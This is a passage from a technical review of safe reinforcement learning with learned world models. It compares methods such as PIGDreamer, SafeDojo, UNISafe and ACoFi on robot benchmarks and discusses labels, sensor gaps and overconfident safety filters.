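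PIGDreamer trains two versions of DreamerV3's world model side by side, one on camera images and the other on the true state, such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. In imagined rollouts, the actor chooses each action from the camera model's latent state alone, and both models predict what follows. The critics take both latent states as input, so they can penalize an action that leads towards a hazard the camera doesn't show.

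Training also pulls the camera model's latent state towards one computed from both kinds of input. This teaches the model to infer what the camera doesn't show, for instance from recent images. When Dongchi Huang and colleagues removed this step, PIGDreamer did only slightly better than with no privileged information.

The paper also offers a proof that agents without privileged information underestimate danger, but the proof assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest value, which makes sense for reward but not for cost. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and driving into it costs 1. An agent that knows where the hazard is can avoid it, so its expected cost is 0, while an agent that has to guess has an expected cost of 0.5. In the proof's formula, the informed agent takes the most costly action, so its cost is 1. The evidence for PIGDreamer therefore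 comes from its experiments.

Those experiments used five camera tasks, with a cost limit of 2 and three training runs of four million steps. The paper gives two sets of costs for four of the tasks without explaining the difference. PIGDreamer's average cost is 6.0, three times the limit, in a comparison with model-free agents, and 1.3, within the limit, in a comparison with another way of using privileged information.

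On Guard, a separate benchmark with four-legged and humanoid robots, PIGDreamer earned 136% more reward than SafeDreamer and took 28% longer to train. Most of the gain came from one task, where the reward rose from 2.5 to 14.2. The privileged information improved the robots' performance on this benchmark but not their safety, since the average safety cost was 4.6 for PIGDreamer and 4.2 for SafeDreamer.

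### Teaching a robot arm inside generated video

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains one inside a world model that generates video:

1. From one starting image and instruction, the policy samples 16 attempts at the task.
2. The world model predicts a video of each attempt, eight movements at a time.
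3. A classifier scores each predicted frame for success. A small network, the safety head, estimates the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each step.
4. An attempt's reward is its average success score. Its cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
5. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat attempts that had a higher reward and a lower cost than the others in the group. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of cost, and it rises when the average cost exceeds 0.2.

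Averaging only the highest probabilities keeps the many low-risk steps in a long attempt from masking a short collision. If an attempt has 240 steps, with a contact probability of 0.9 in 16 of them and 0.01 in the rest, the average is 0.07 over all steps, well within the limit, but 0.9 over the 16 riskiest.

The main tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tasks in which an arm moves objects around an obstacle. On Level I the obstacle is near the object the arm has to pick up, and on Level II it is farther away, in the path of the movement. The policies trained only on Level I. Every method started from the same policy, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations. AEGIS adds a safety filter to this policy, and SafeVLA trains it further with constrained reinforcement learning but no world model.

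| Method | Level I: completed | Level I: completed safely | Level I: no collision | Level II: completed safely | Level II: no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% | 43.4% | 70.6% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 30.5% | 88.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 49.5% | 75.9% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 49.6% | 73.8% |

SafeDojo's safe-success rate on Level I was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of SafeVLA, the best alternative. Nearly all of the gain came from completing more tasks. The share of episodes without a collision was only 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. SafeDojo's collisions were shorter, averaging 10.6 steps of contact per episode against SafeVLA's 16.1. On Level II the two methods had almost the same safe-success rate, and SafeVLA had slightly fewer collisions.

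In imagination, the policy's average predicted cost was 0.10, half its limit, but in the simulator the arm still hit something in 27% of Level I episodes. Some of the tuning may also have inflated the results, because the researchers compared starting values for the multiplier on one of the 16 test tasks. The safe-success rate on that task ranged from 26% to 58% depending on the value chosen.

SafeDojo had a much larger lead on real Franka robot arms, over five tasks with ten trials each. It completed 76% of trials, and 70% without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA's rates were 40% and 36%. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but has no safety constraint, completed 66% of trials but only 22% safely. With 50 trials per method, SafeDojo's safe-success rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%, which is still above SafeVLA's range of 24% to 50%. However, the published rates count contact only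 in completed trials, so they don't show how often SafeDojo hit the obstacle in the 12 trials it failed.

### The results side by side

Most of the table covers the easier Goal task with the Car robot because several of these studies use it. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) adds another result for this task. In its method, ITES, one policy picks safe intermediate goals and another learns to reach them in a world model.

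| Agent | Task | Observations | Cost limit | Training steps | Final cost | Reward | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | Car, Goal | Camera | 25 | 1 million | 23.1 | 1.28 times PPO's | — |
| PPO with Lagrangian | Car, Goal | Lidar, own motion | 25 | 5 million | 30.5 | 18.4 | — |
| ITES | Car, Goal | Lidar, own motion | 40 | — | 21.7 | 18.3 | 40 in each of 5 runs |
| PIGDreamer | Car, Goal | Camera | 2 | 4 million | 4.2 or 0.9 | 14.5 or 17.4 | 10 in each of 3 runs |
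| SPOWL | Car, Goal | Lidar, own motion | 0.1, discounted | 5 million | 1.0 | 31.3 | — |
| SafeDreamer, rerun | Car, Goal | Lidar, own motion | 2 | 5 million | 0.0 | 6.6 | — |
| SafeDreamer, original | Five tasks | Two cameras | 2 | 2 million | 94.3% below LAMBDA's | Similar to LAMBDA's | 10 in each of 5 runs |
| Younger's planner | Point, Goal, both levels | Lidar, own motion | No violation | About 1 million recorded | 21% of episodes | At most 1.9 | 240 |
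| SafeDojo | SafeLIBERO, Level I | Camera, instruction | 0.2, predicted | 20–100 policy updates | 27% of episodes | 64.5% completed | About 800 |
| SafeDojo | Franka arms | Camera, instruction | 0.2, predicted | — | At least 6% of trials | 76% completed | 50 |

The rerun of SafeDreamer has the lowest cost in the table, but it earned only about a fifth of SPOWL's reward. The figure of 800 episodes for SafeDojo is inferred from its published rates, which are all in steps of 2% per task.

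### Why the rows are hard to compare

An agent's final cost depends on its cost limit. ITES had a limit of 40, so its cost of 21.7 is within the limit, but the same cost would exceed PIGDreamer's. Gorbov and colleagues also judge SafeDreamer by the limit of 40 and describe it as too conservative, although its own limit was 2. Their SafeDreamer figures for the easier Goal task, with the Point and Car robots, are identical to those of Latyshev and colleagues, and the two papers share authors, so the figures don't count as a second rerun. SPOWL's limit of 0.1 applies to a discounted estimate of future cost, not to the total for an episode.

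The agents also receive different inputs. Some have lidar and others only cameras. SafeDreamer's original tests added a rear camera, and PIGDreamer used the true positions of hazards during training.

A less visible difference between studies is action repeat, the number of simulator steps for which each action is held. PIGDreamer and SafeDreamer hold each action for four steps. LAMBDA originally held actions for two, so the same number of imagined decisions covered half as much time. When Dongchi Huang and colleagues ran LAMBDA for comparison, they changed its action repeat to four and its limit to 2 but kept its other settings, which its designers had chosen for different conditions.

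An average cost can't be converted into a violation rate. An average cost of 1 could mean that every episode has one step of contact, which is a violation rate of 100%, or that one episode in a hundred has 100 such steps, which is a violation rate of 1%. Younger's 21% and an average cost of 1 therefore don't show which robot is safer. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a study of model-free agents on Safety-Gymnasium, set the limit to 0 and reported each agent's probability of staying safe, which is more useful when a single accident matters.

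Finally, most of the table describes agents after training. On the Car task, SPOWL's final cost was 1.0, but its cost during training averaged 11.3 per 1,000 steps. SOOPER's main advantage is that it kept its average cost within the limit throughout training, which a table of final costs would not show.

### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose a robot has a true violation rate p in each episode and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

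$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works well when n is large.

| Episodes without a violation | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Low nonzero rates are also uncertain. The lowest violation rate for Younger's planner on the easier task was 7% (two of 30 episodes), with a 95% interval of about 2% to 21%.

Average costs have the same problem when accidents are rare but serious. The robot that has 100 steps of contact in one episode out of a hundred has a true average cost of 1 per episode, but its average in a ten-episode test will be 0 about 90% of the time and at least 10 the rest of the time.

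Further tests of one trained policy don't show whether the next training run will produce a safe one. Three safe runs out of three are compatible with a method that produces an unsafe policy 63% of the time, and five out of five are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. Comparing two good agents takes even more data, about 2,300 episodes of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 2% and 1%.

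### Are model-free agents really less safe?

Model-based agents have reached much lower costs than model-free ones on these benchmarks, but the agents being compared often have different goals. Dongchi Huang and colleagues compared PIGDreamer, which had a cost limit of 2, with model-free results from SafePO, a library of such methods, where the limit was 25. On the Car task, TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty earned a reward of 22.2 at a cost of 26.2, more reward than PIGDreamer earned in either set of results. For someone who can accept a cost of 25, the model-free agent may be the better choice. On Push, PIGDreamer is clearly better, with a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 0.4, compared with the model-free agent's 0.6 at a cost of 21.7.

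Simple model-free methods can also stay reliably within a generous cost limit. In *CRAX* (2026), a fast-simulation benchmark, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty was the only baseline to keep its cost under 25 in every environment on Levels 2 and 3.

The strongest argument for a world model is that it needs less experience. When Latyshev and colleagues gave every agent five million steps and the same sensors, SPOWL earned more reward than all the constrained model-free agents on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, Button, one model-free agent matched SPOWL's reward but incurred ten times the safety cost. However, five million steps is short for a model-free agent. The model-free agents controlling the Doggo robot had a reward of zero at that point, and the original Safety Gym experiments had trained Doggo for a hundred million steps. The comparison therefore shows that SPOWL learns faster,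 but it doesn't show whether the model-free agents would catch up with more training.

Training with less experience can also mean fewer accidents. SafeDojo's world model and safety head used 750 recorded attempts with collisions for each group of four tasks, and the policy then trained without causing any more collisions. One SafeVLA policy made 4,282 unsafe attempts while learning a single group. All of these attempts were simulated, but the difference would matter on a real robot arm.

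The drawback of these model-based methods is their computing time. SafeDreamer needed about 28 hours on a data-centre graphics processor for two million steps, and PIGDreamer needed about 34. On a cheaper processor, SafeDreamer took 34 hours on Safety Gym tasks, while ITES, which has a simpler world model, took 12. SafeDojo trained its policies on 32 processors. A model-free agent could use those hours to gather far more experience in a fast simulator, but not on a real robot, which can't move faster than it does in normal use.

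## What safety-relevant information does a learned model miss?

More experience improves a model only in what the data record. Suppose a kitchen robot must not burn the food. If nobody labelled burnt food as a harm, the cost model will predict no cost for burning it. Even if the labels are right, an ordinary camera may not show how hot the pan is. And if smoke does appear in the image, the encoder may leave it out of the latent state because a wisp of smoke covers few pixels.

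### Where the labels come from

In Safety Gym, the simulator calculates the exact cost of every step. Some research on camera-based safety filters, such as *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), also takes its failure labels from a simulator. A robot in a home has no simulator to supply these costs or labels. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, argue that the hard part is writing the cost function, which the designers of a benchmark have already done.

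Some safety costs are easy to write, such as one for coming too close to a fixed obstacle. But *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) points out that no fixed distance captures failures such as destabilising a stack or putting something heavy on a fragile surface. It suggests showing a vision-language model images and asking it whether the robot has broken a rule written in plain English.

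Haroon and Fleming instead replaced the cost of each step with two easier judgments: which of two short clips is safer, and whether a whole episode went over its cost limit. They trained a network on the comparisons to score recorded episodes, then used 200 of the yes-or-no judgments to set the minimum score for episodes the policy would imitate. The resulting policies stayed within the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, as many as when the policy imitated only episodes known to be within the limit. The method can also certify that at most a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe, with at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate. It could do so for only four tasks, and the certificate covers the training data, not the policy.

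*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses even less information, only a single "stop" at the first unsafe step of an episode. The method trains a network to predict, after each step, whether the episode will end in a stop. The change in the prediction becomes the cost of that step. If the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the fourth step brings a stop, the costs are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The last cost includes a correction of 0.1 to make the total exactly 1. The agent therefore learns that danger was building up before the stop. Violations fell roughly fivefold in simulated motorway driving and a simulated arm task. Gelo and colleagues caution that the method finds situations that tend to precede a stop, not necessarily the actions that caused it.

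Both studies used the benchmark's cost function or an automatic rule, rather than a person, to provide the labels. The results show that an agent can learn from fewer labels, but they do not show that people would notice the right harms. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) proposes using human comparisons for the reward and human safe-or-unsafe labels for the cost.

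### Asking a person to explain

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, did use real people. Their method, DROPJ, teaches a car in a racing game to stay off the grass:

1. It trains a world model on 600 recorded episodes of a person playing the game, mostly safely but with some deliberate mistakes.
2. A person drives inside the world model for about five minutes and visits the grass on purpose.
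3. The person watches pairs of short clips from this imagined driving and says whether each is safe. If both are, the person also chooses the better one.
4. A network learns a reward from the answers, and an MPC planner uses it to drive the car in the real game.

The network gives each clip a total reward R, and the difference between two clips determines how likely the person is to prefer the first:

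$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

The person's reason for choosing a clip affects what the car learns. When both clips are safe, the training target for the better one is a probability of 0.75, which the network matches exactly when it gives that clip a reward ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than the other's. When only one clip is safe, its target is 1, which no finite difference in reward can produce, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

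With 500 answers, which took about 66 minutes, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with preferences alone. It slowed down for bends and earned less reward. The car still hardly touched the grass when Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. Wrong answers about unsafe clips did much more damage, and the method failed once more than about 15% of them were wrong. Two people labelled the same 600 pairs of clips and disagreed on only 6 of the 293 pairs that showed danger and that both had answered. They both skipped 172 pairs, some because the clip was ambiguous and others because the world model had produced a nonsensical image.

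DROPJ learns one reward that includes safety, so the designer can't set a cost limit. In a version of the game with potholes, giving the grass more weight than the potholes made the car drive through potholes more often, and the opposite weighting made it drive on the grass more often. Ray and colleagues' objection to penalties applies to these weights too. The person can label only what appears in the world model's images, so if the model leaves out potholes, the person can't label them.

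### Searching for a better cost

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) addressed a different weakness in cost functions. In its Safety Gym tasks, a hazard had zero cost until the robot was inside it, so the agent learned nothing from a near miss. Even with a cost limit of zero, CPO and PPO with a Lagrangian penalty still had violations at the end of training. Lowering the limit to −1 eliminated CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward, and it made little difference to PPO. Adding a cost for every step towards a hazard worked fairly well for PPO but badly reduced CPO's reward.

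AutoCost automatically searches for an extra cost to add to the ordinary one. The extra cost is the output of a 41-parameter network that takes the robot's hazard sensor readings as input. The search starts with 50 random networks and trains both algorithms with each one. It keeps the 10% of networks that lead to the lowest ordinary cost, or to the highest reward if enough of them reach zero ordinary cost. It then changes these networks at random to produce the next generation. Each generation takes 100 training runs, which is feasible only in a simulator.

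The winning network added a cost when the robot was near a hazard, much like a safety margin. With this extra cost, both algorithms reached zero violations on the original task and in three settings the search had not used: pushing a box, avoiding pillars, and controlling the Car robot. With the Doggo robot, only PPO learned a useful policy without violations. Agents earned less reward with the extra cost than without it, but more than with a hand-made margin wide enough to prevent all violations.

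The search scores every candidate by the ordinary cost, so it can help an agent avoid only those harms that the designer has already defined.

### What a camera can't show

Correct labels don't help if the robot's sensors can't detect the harm. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this with a real robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. They trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on both camera and infrared images, using temperature labels from the infrared camera for both models. In each model, they trained a worst-moment critic and a backup policy, as in LatentSafe.

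The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20. The camera-only filter's critic usually detected the danger early enough, but its backup policy left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded sequence, the camera-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. A policy trained inside such a model does not learn that lifting the pan prevents overheating.

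Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations don't reveal whether the robot is violating the constraint now. In a prediction gap, the robot can see a failure once it happens but can't see it coming. To test a prediction gap, they had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice, so a camera could show spilt rice but not what was inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

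An estimation gap can reward the wrong behaviour. Kim and colleagues simulated a vehicle that heats up on a hot plate but looks burnt only after it leaves the plate. With infrared, the safety policy drove the vehicle off the plate before it overheated. With only a camera, the policy stopped the vehicle on the plate, where the images never showed damage.

### Testing a sensor before relying on it

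Accuracy is a poor test of whether a sensor reveals danger, because a classifier that calls every image safe can still score well. A better test asks how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the image, and H(Y | X) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the mutual information, I(Y; X). The ratio I(Y; X)/H(Y) is 0 if the image gives no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label completely.

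Suppose 100 camera images fall into two groups. One has 80 images, of which 8 are unsafe, and the other has 20, of which 12 are unsafe. A classifier that labels the second group unsafe is right 84% of the time but misses 8 of the 20 unsafe images. Knowing an image's group reduces the entropy of its safety label from 0.72 to 0.57 bits, which removes only 21% of the uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues estimated this ratio by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe cases and the accuracy on unsafe ones.

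| Task and sensor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 87% | 63% | 22% |
| Wax, infrared | 97% | 98% | 80% |
| Rice, camera | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Rice, touch | 84% | 69% | 22% |

The last column shows that the camera revealed little about the wax's temperature, despite its 87% accuracy. For the rice, the camera scores very well because the label is based on visible grains. The test covers only the present moment, so it can't detect a prediction gap. Kim and colleagues therefore also had each model predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predictions with what happened. Both rice models were right at least about 98% of the time, but when they disagreed, the one with touch was right in three quarters of cases.

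The wax estimates come from only 40 recordings, of which the researchers held out four for evaluation. The test uses the encoder's output, so a low score doesn't show whether the sensor missed the information or the encoder dropped it.

### Making do with a camera

A robot may have to work without the better sensor. For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that received only camera images but learned to reconstruct the infrared images as well. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. PIGDreamer also used information in training that the robot lacked afterwards.

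With this encoder, the camera images removed 15% of the uncertainty about the temperature, no more than before the extra training. The model probably learned that lifting a pan cools it, which is enough to choose the right action but not to time it correctly. The filter intervened earlier than the filter with infrared did, and at much more variable temperatures.

For the rice, the researchers used conformal calibration to set the predicted spill probability at which the robot should stop pouring. They aimed to let through at most 12% of the movements that cause a spill. The threshold was 0.24 with touch and 0.02 with the camera alone. After calibration, the two filters were about equally safe, each allowing a spill in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the target. But the camera-only filter was far less useful because it blocked most harmless pours. With an empty bottle, it allowed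 only 18% of the pours, while the filter with touch allowed 60%.

Both remedies depend on knowing what information the model is missing. Kim and colleagues designed their tasks around one hidden quantity, and they acknowledge that missing information is harder to identify in more complex settings.

### What the encoder drops

Mootz and colleagues studied a planner that steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze in which a block appears in a random place. The camera images show this hazard, but the ball's position and speed, which the encoder also receives, don't reveal it.

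One experiment tested whether the latent state includes the block, using 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, speed and proposed action. Only the block's position differed, making the action safe in one scene and causing a collision in the other. A filter built on the world model's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs. The world model learns by predicting its own next latent state and the ball's actions, without reconstructing images. A block that the ball seldom touches probably matters little for either prediction. SafeDreamer's cost also failed to fall when its designers removed image reconstruction.

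A filter that can't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones blocks safe actions along with dangerous ones. Mootz and colleagues measure this by dividing recorded latent states and actions into cells of similar cases and calculating the overlap, which is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a dangerous one.

Suppose the data contain 20 similar pushes, of which 14 are safe and 6 lead to a collision with a block. An encoder that drops all information about the block puts all 20 in one cell. The overlap is 100%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 14 safe pushes to stop the 6 collisions. An encoder that keeps most of the information about the block might put 12 safe pushes in one cell and the other 2 in a second cell with the 6 collisions. The overlap is then 2/14, or 14%, and the filter has to refuse only 2 safe pushes. In general, a filter that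 makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous case must refuse every cell that contains a dangerous case, including the safe cases in it.

The overlap also depends on cell size. If every case had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so comparisons between encoders should use the same number of cells.

### Where to add the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels to build a filter that refuses dangerous actions. The first leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on its latent state. The second adds the labels to the world model's training. The third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone, and only the filter uses that encoder. They calibrated every filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. When a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

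| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | — | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The filter with the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the others, and the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. This filter also distinguished the two scenes in 86% of the pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's training changed little, and the resulting filter distinguished the scenes in only 10% of the pairs. That result comes from a single training run with one label weight, so a heavier weight might have had a larger effect.

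The fourth column shows that calibration can hide a filter's failure on one kind of danger. All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, as intended, but the filter on the unchanged world model accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block. Its overall rate stayed low because most of the dangerous cases were collisions with walls.

With the separate encoder, 6% of episodes ended in a wall contact, compared with 1% or less with the other two filters. This may be partly because the other two permanently stopped the ball in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal, which also kept it from hitting a wall. A filter that read the exact state from the simulator had wall contacts in 3% of episodes, so the separate encoder still missed some avoidable contacts.

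Refusals also depend on the classifier. A classifier given the complete, exact state refused 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier on the separate encoder. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model, and a world model that reconstructs images might have kept information about the block. With any world model, a separate encoder that learns only from safety labels gets no training signal to keep information about harms the labels omit.

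Islam and Huber (2026) note in *TaskSense* that training a model to reconstruct the whole image makes it use capacity on the background, which weakens what it learns about small but important details. Their version of DreamerV3 learns to mask parts of the image before encoding it and reconstructs only the rest. It learns what to keep by predicting the robot's actions from changes in the image. It performed about as well as DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and better when the background was distracting. Islam and Huber did not design it for safety, and it might mask a vase that the robot has never touched, because the vase reveals nothing about how the robot moved.

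### Recognising danger without knowing what to do

A latent state can contain enough information to recognise danger but not enough to choose a safe action, as in the wax example. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested this for vision-language-action models. Its filter takes several actions proposed by the robot's policy, predicts the outcome of each, and executes the one with the fewest predicted violations. When the filter used an exact copy of the simulator to predict outcomes, safety improved for all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, with gains of 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on two of the benchmarks.

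Learned critics did far worse, ranking actions proposed in the same state little better than chance. They identified dangerous states no better than a critic that was not given the proposed action.

The usual tests can miss this weakness because they mix cases from many states. A critic that rates every movement near a glass as risky and every movement elsewhere as safe may look accurate over a whole dataset, but it can't help a robot decide how to reach past the glass. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* recommends testing how well a model ranks different actions from a single state. This is easy in a simulator, which can return to the same state and try each action in turn.

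## What happens when the learned model is confidently wrong?

In Younger's tests, the learned barrier flagged most violations in advance, so a better response to these warnings might have prevented some of them. A confidently wrong model gives no such warning, because it predicts little or no cost for an action that will cause harm and its output shows no sign of uncertainty.

### How a search finds the errors

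A planner tends to choose plans whose cost the model underestimates. In the earlier example, for instance, every plan had a true cost of 3, the limit was 2, and the model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the predicted cost of the safest-looking plan in that example, averaged over many searches.

| Plans sampled | Lowest predicted cost | True cost of that plan |
|---|---|---|
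| 10 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 3 |

The plan that looks safest is exactly as dangerous as the rest. It comes first only because the model underestimated its cost the most.

Checking each plan with five networks helps if the networks make different errors. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five predict a cost of 2 or less for the same plan is about 6 in a billion. If all five make the same error, the chance is still 2.3%, and their predictions would agree for every plan that passes.

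A shield can have the same problem, because its backup policy learns to choose the actions that its critic rates as safest. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that had to avoid two areas. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the world model simulated the car driving into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A backup policy trained on such predictions could learn to drive into the forbidden area to reach safety.

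Gaps in the data can also make a model too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained a version of LatentSafe on a world model whose training data only showed the car going straight or turning left. The filter then classed states as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to avoid the obstacle, which would cause unnecessary interventions. It is more dangerous for the data to lack the hazard itself, as in the earlier example.

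### Treating disagreement as a hazard

Seo and colleagues extended LatentSafe to keep the robot away from situations that the model can't predict reliably. Their filter, UNISafe, trains several extra networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement as

$$u=H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),$$

where p_k is the prediction of network k, a probability distribution, and H is a form of entropy. The first term measures the total uncertainty in the pooled predictions. The second subtracts the randomness that each network already expects, leaving an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

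Suppose four networks predict whether a block will fall left or right. If each gives both outcomes a 50% chance, both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement u is 0, because the networks all predict a random outcome. If two give left a 100% chance and the other two give right a 100% chance, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is 0, so u is 1 bit.

UNISafe sets a threshold ε for u by conformal calibration and changes the margin that its worst-moment critic learns from:

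$$\tilde\ell=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\varepsilon-u)\big\}.$$

ℓ is the usual safety margin, and κ is a positive constant. When disagreement exceeds the threshold, the new margin is negative, as it would be after a crash. The critic therefore learns to warn about actions that lead towards unpredictable states, and the backup policy learns to avoid those states. If even the backup's action causes too much disagreement, a version of the filter stops the robot so that a person can step in.

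In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tried the filters with a Dreamer policy and with a policy trained to imitate safe demonstrations.

| Task policy | Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Dreamer | LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
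| Dreamer | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | LatentSafe | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

Apart from one variant of it, UNISafe had the fewest failures with both policies. With the imitation policy, LatentSafe led to more failures than using no filter, so an overconfident filter can cause failures as well as miss them. UNISafe's caution often made the arm run out of time. The variant, which did not separate randomness from lack of knowledge, failed in 18% of trials with the Dreamer policy, slightly less often than UNISafe, but left 28% unfinished.

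The researchers then trained a real Franka arm to play Jenga, in which a player pulls blocks out of a tower without knocking it down. The world model learned from 720 recordings, only 90 of which showed failures. When the arm replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, it failed 82% of the time with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can prevent known bad actions from causing a collapse. However, a recorded sequence doesn't adapt after the filter intervenes, so the test doesn't measure how often the arm could still have finished its task.

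The advantage also depends on how sparse the data are. In a driving test with 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones, LatentSafe classed 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 500 or more random drives, the two critics were equally accurate.

### When the networks agree on the wrong answer

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even where disagreement is low. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found one way this happens in Dreamer-style models. They started 50-step imagined sequences from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks and measured how far the imagined body positions drifted from the real ones.

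Disagreement between the networks was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in familiar situations, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. The imagined sequences had drifted back towards states common in the training data, where the networks agreed. By contrast, a model that predicted body positions directly, without a latent state, became unstable and showed high disagreement in unfamiliar situations.

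The Dreamer-style models also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues did not test cost, but the same drift could lead the models to underestimate it. If most of the training data show safe behaviour, a model that drifts back towards familiar states will tend to predict that dangerous situations will end safely. UNISafe's critic learned from imagined sequences of up to 30 steps in the arm tasks, so the later steps could be wrong without being flagged.

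A change in the environment can be even harder to detect. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives at a constant speed, then added a slippery area where the simulated car moved 1.5 times faster. LatentSafe and UNISafe both let the car hit an obstacle. Disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed below its threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the slippery area than outside it. All the networks had learned from drives at the original speed, so more networks trained on the same data would probably have made the same wrong prediction.

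A third filter, ACoFi, also failed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes this filter, which adjusts its threshold while the robot is running. After each step, ACoFi compares the critic's estimate for the chosen action with a new estimate based on the next observation. If the first estimate was too optimistic, the filter becomes more cautious. In the slippery area, however, the comparison showed no such error for several steps. The critic had learned inside the wrong world model, so its estimates could agree with each other while being wrong about the car.

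The original tests of ACoFi have a related weakness. Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned critic gave it a negative value, not when a collision occurred. On the harder Goal task with the Car, unsafe steps per 1,000 fell from 140 with a fixed threshold to between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on the settings. This shows that the car spent more time in states the critic rated as safe, which is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in collisions.

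### Comparing each prediction with what happened

Cao and Bansal's remedy measures the world model's error directly. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. It computes the latent state z_t from the new observation and compares it with the state ẑ_t that the model had predicted. The error is the distance between them, $e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|$.
2. It uses the recent errors to set a radius q around the model's next prediction. The radius can't exceed a maximum that the designer calibrates beforehand.
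3. It searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value.
4. If that value is too low, the backup policy takes over.

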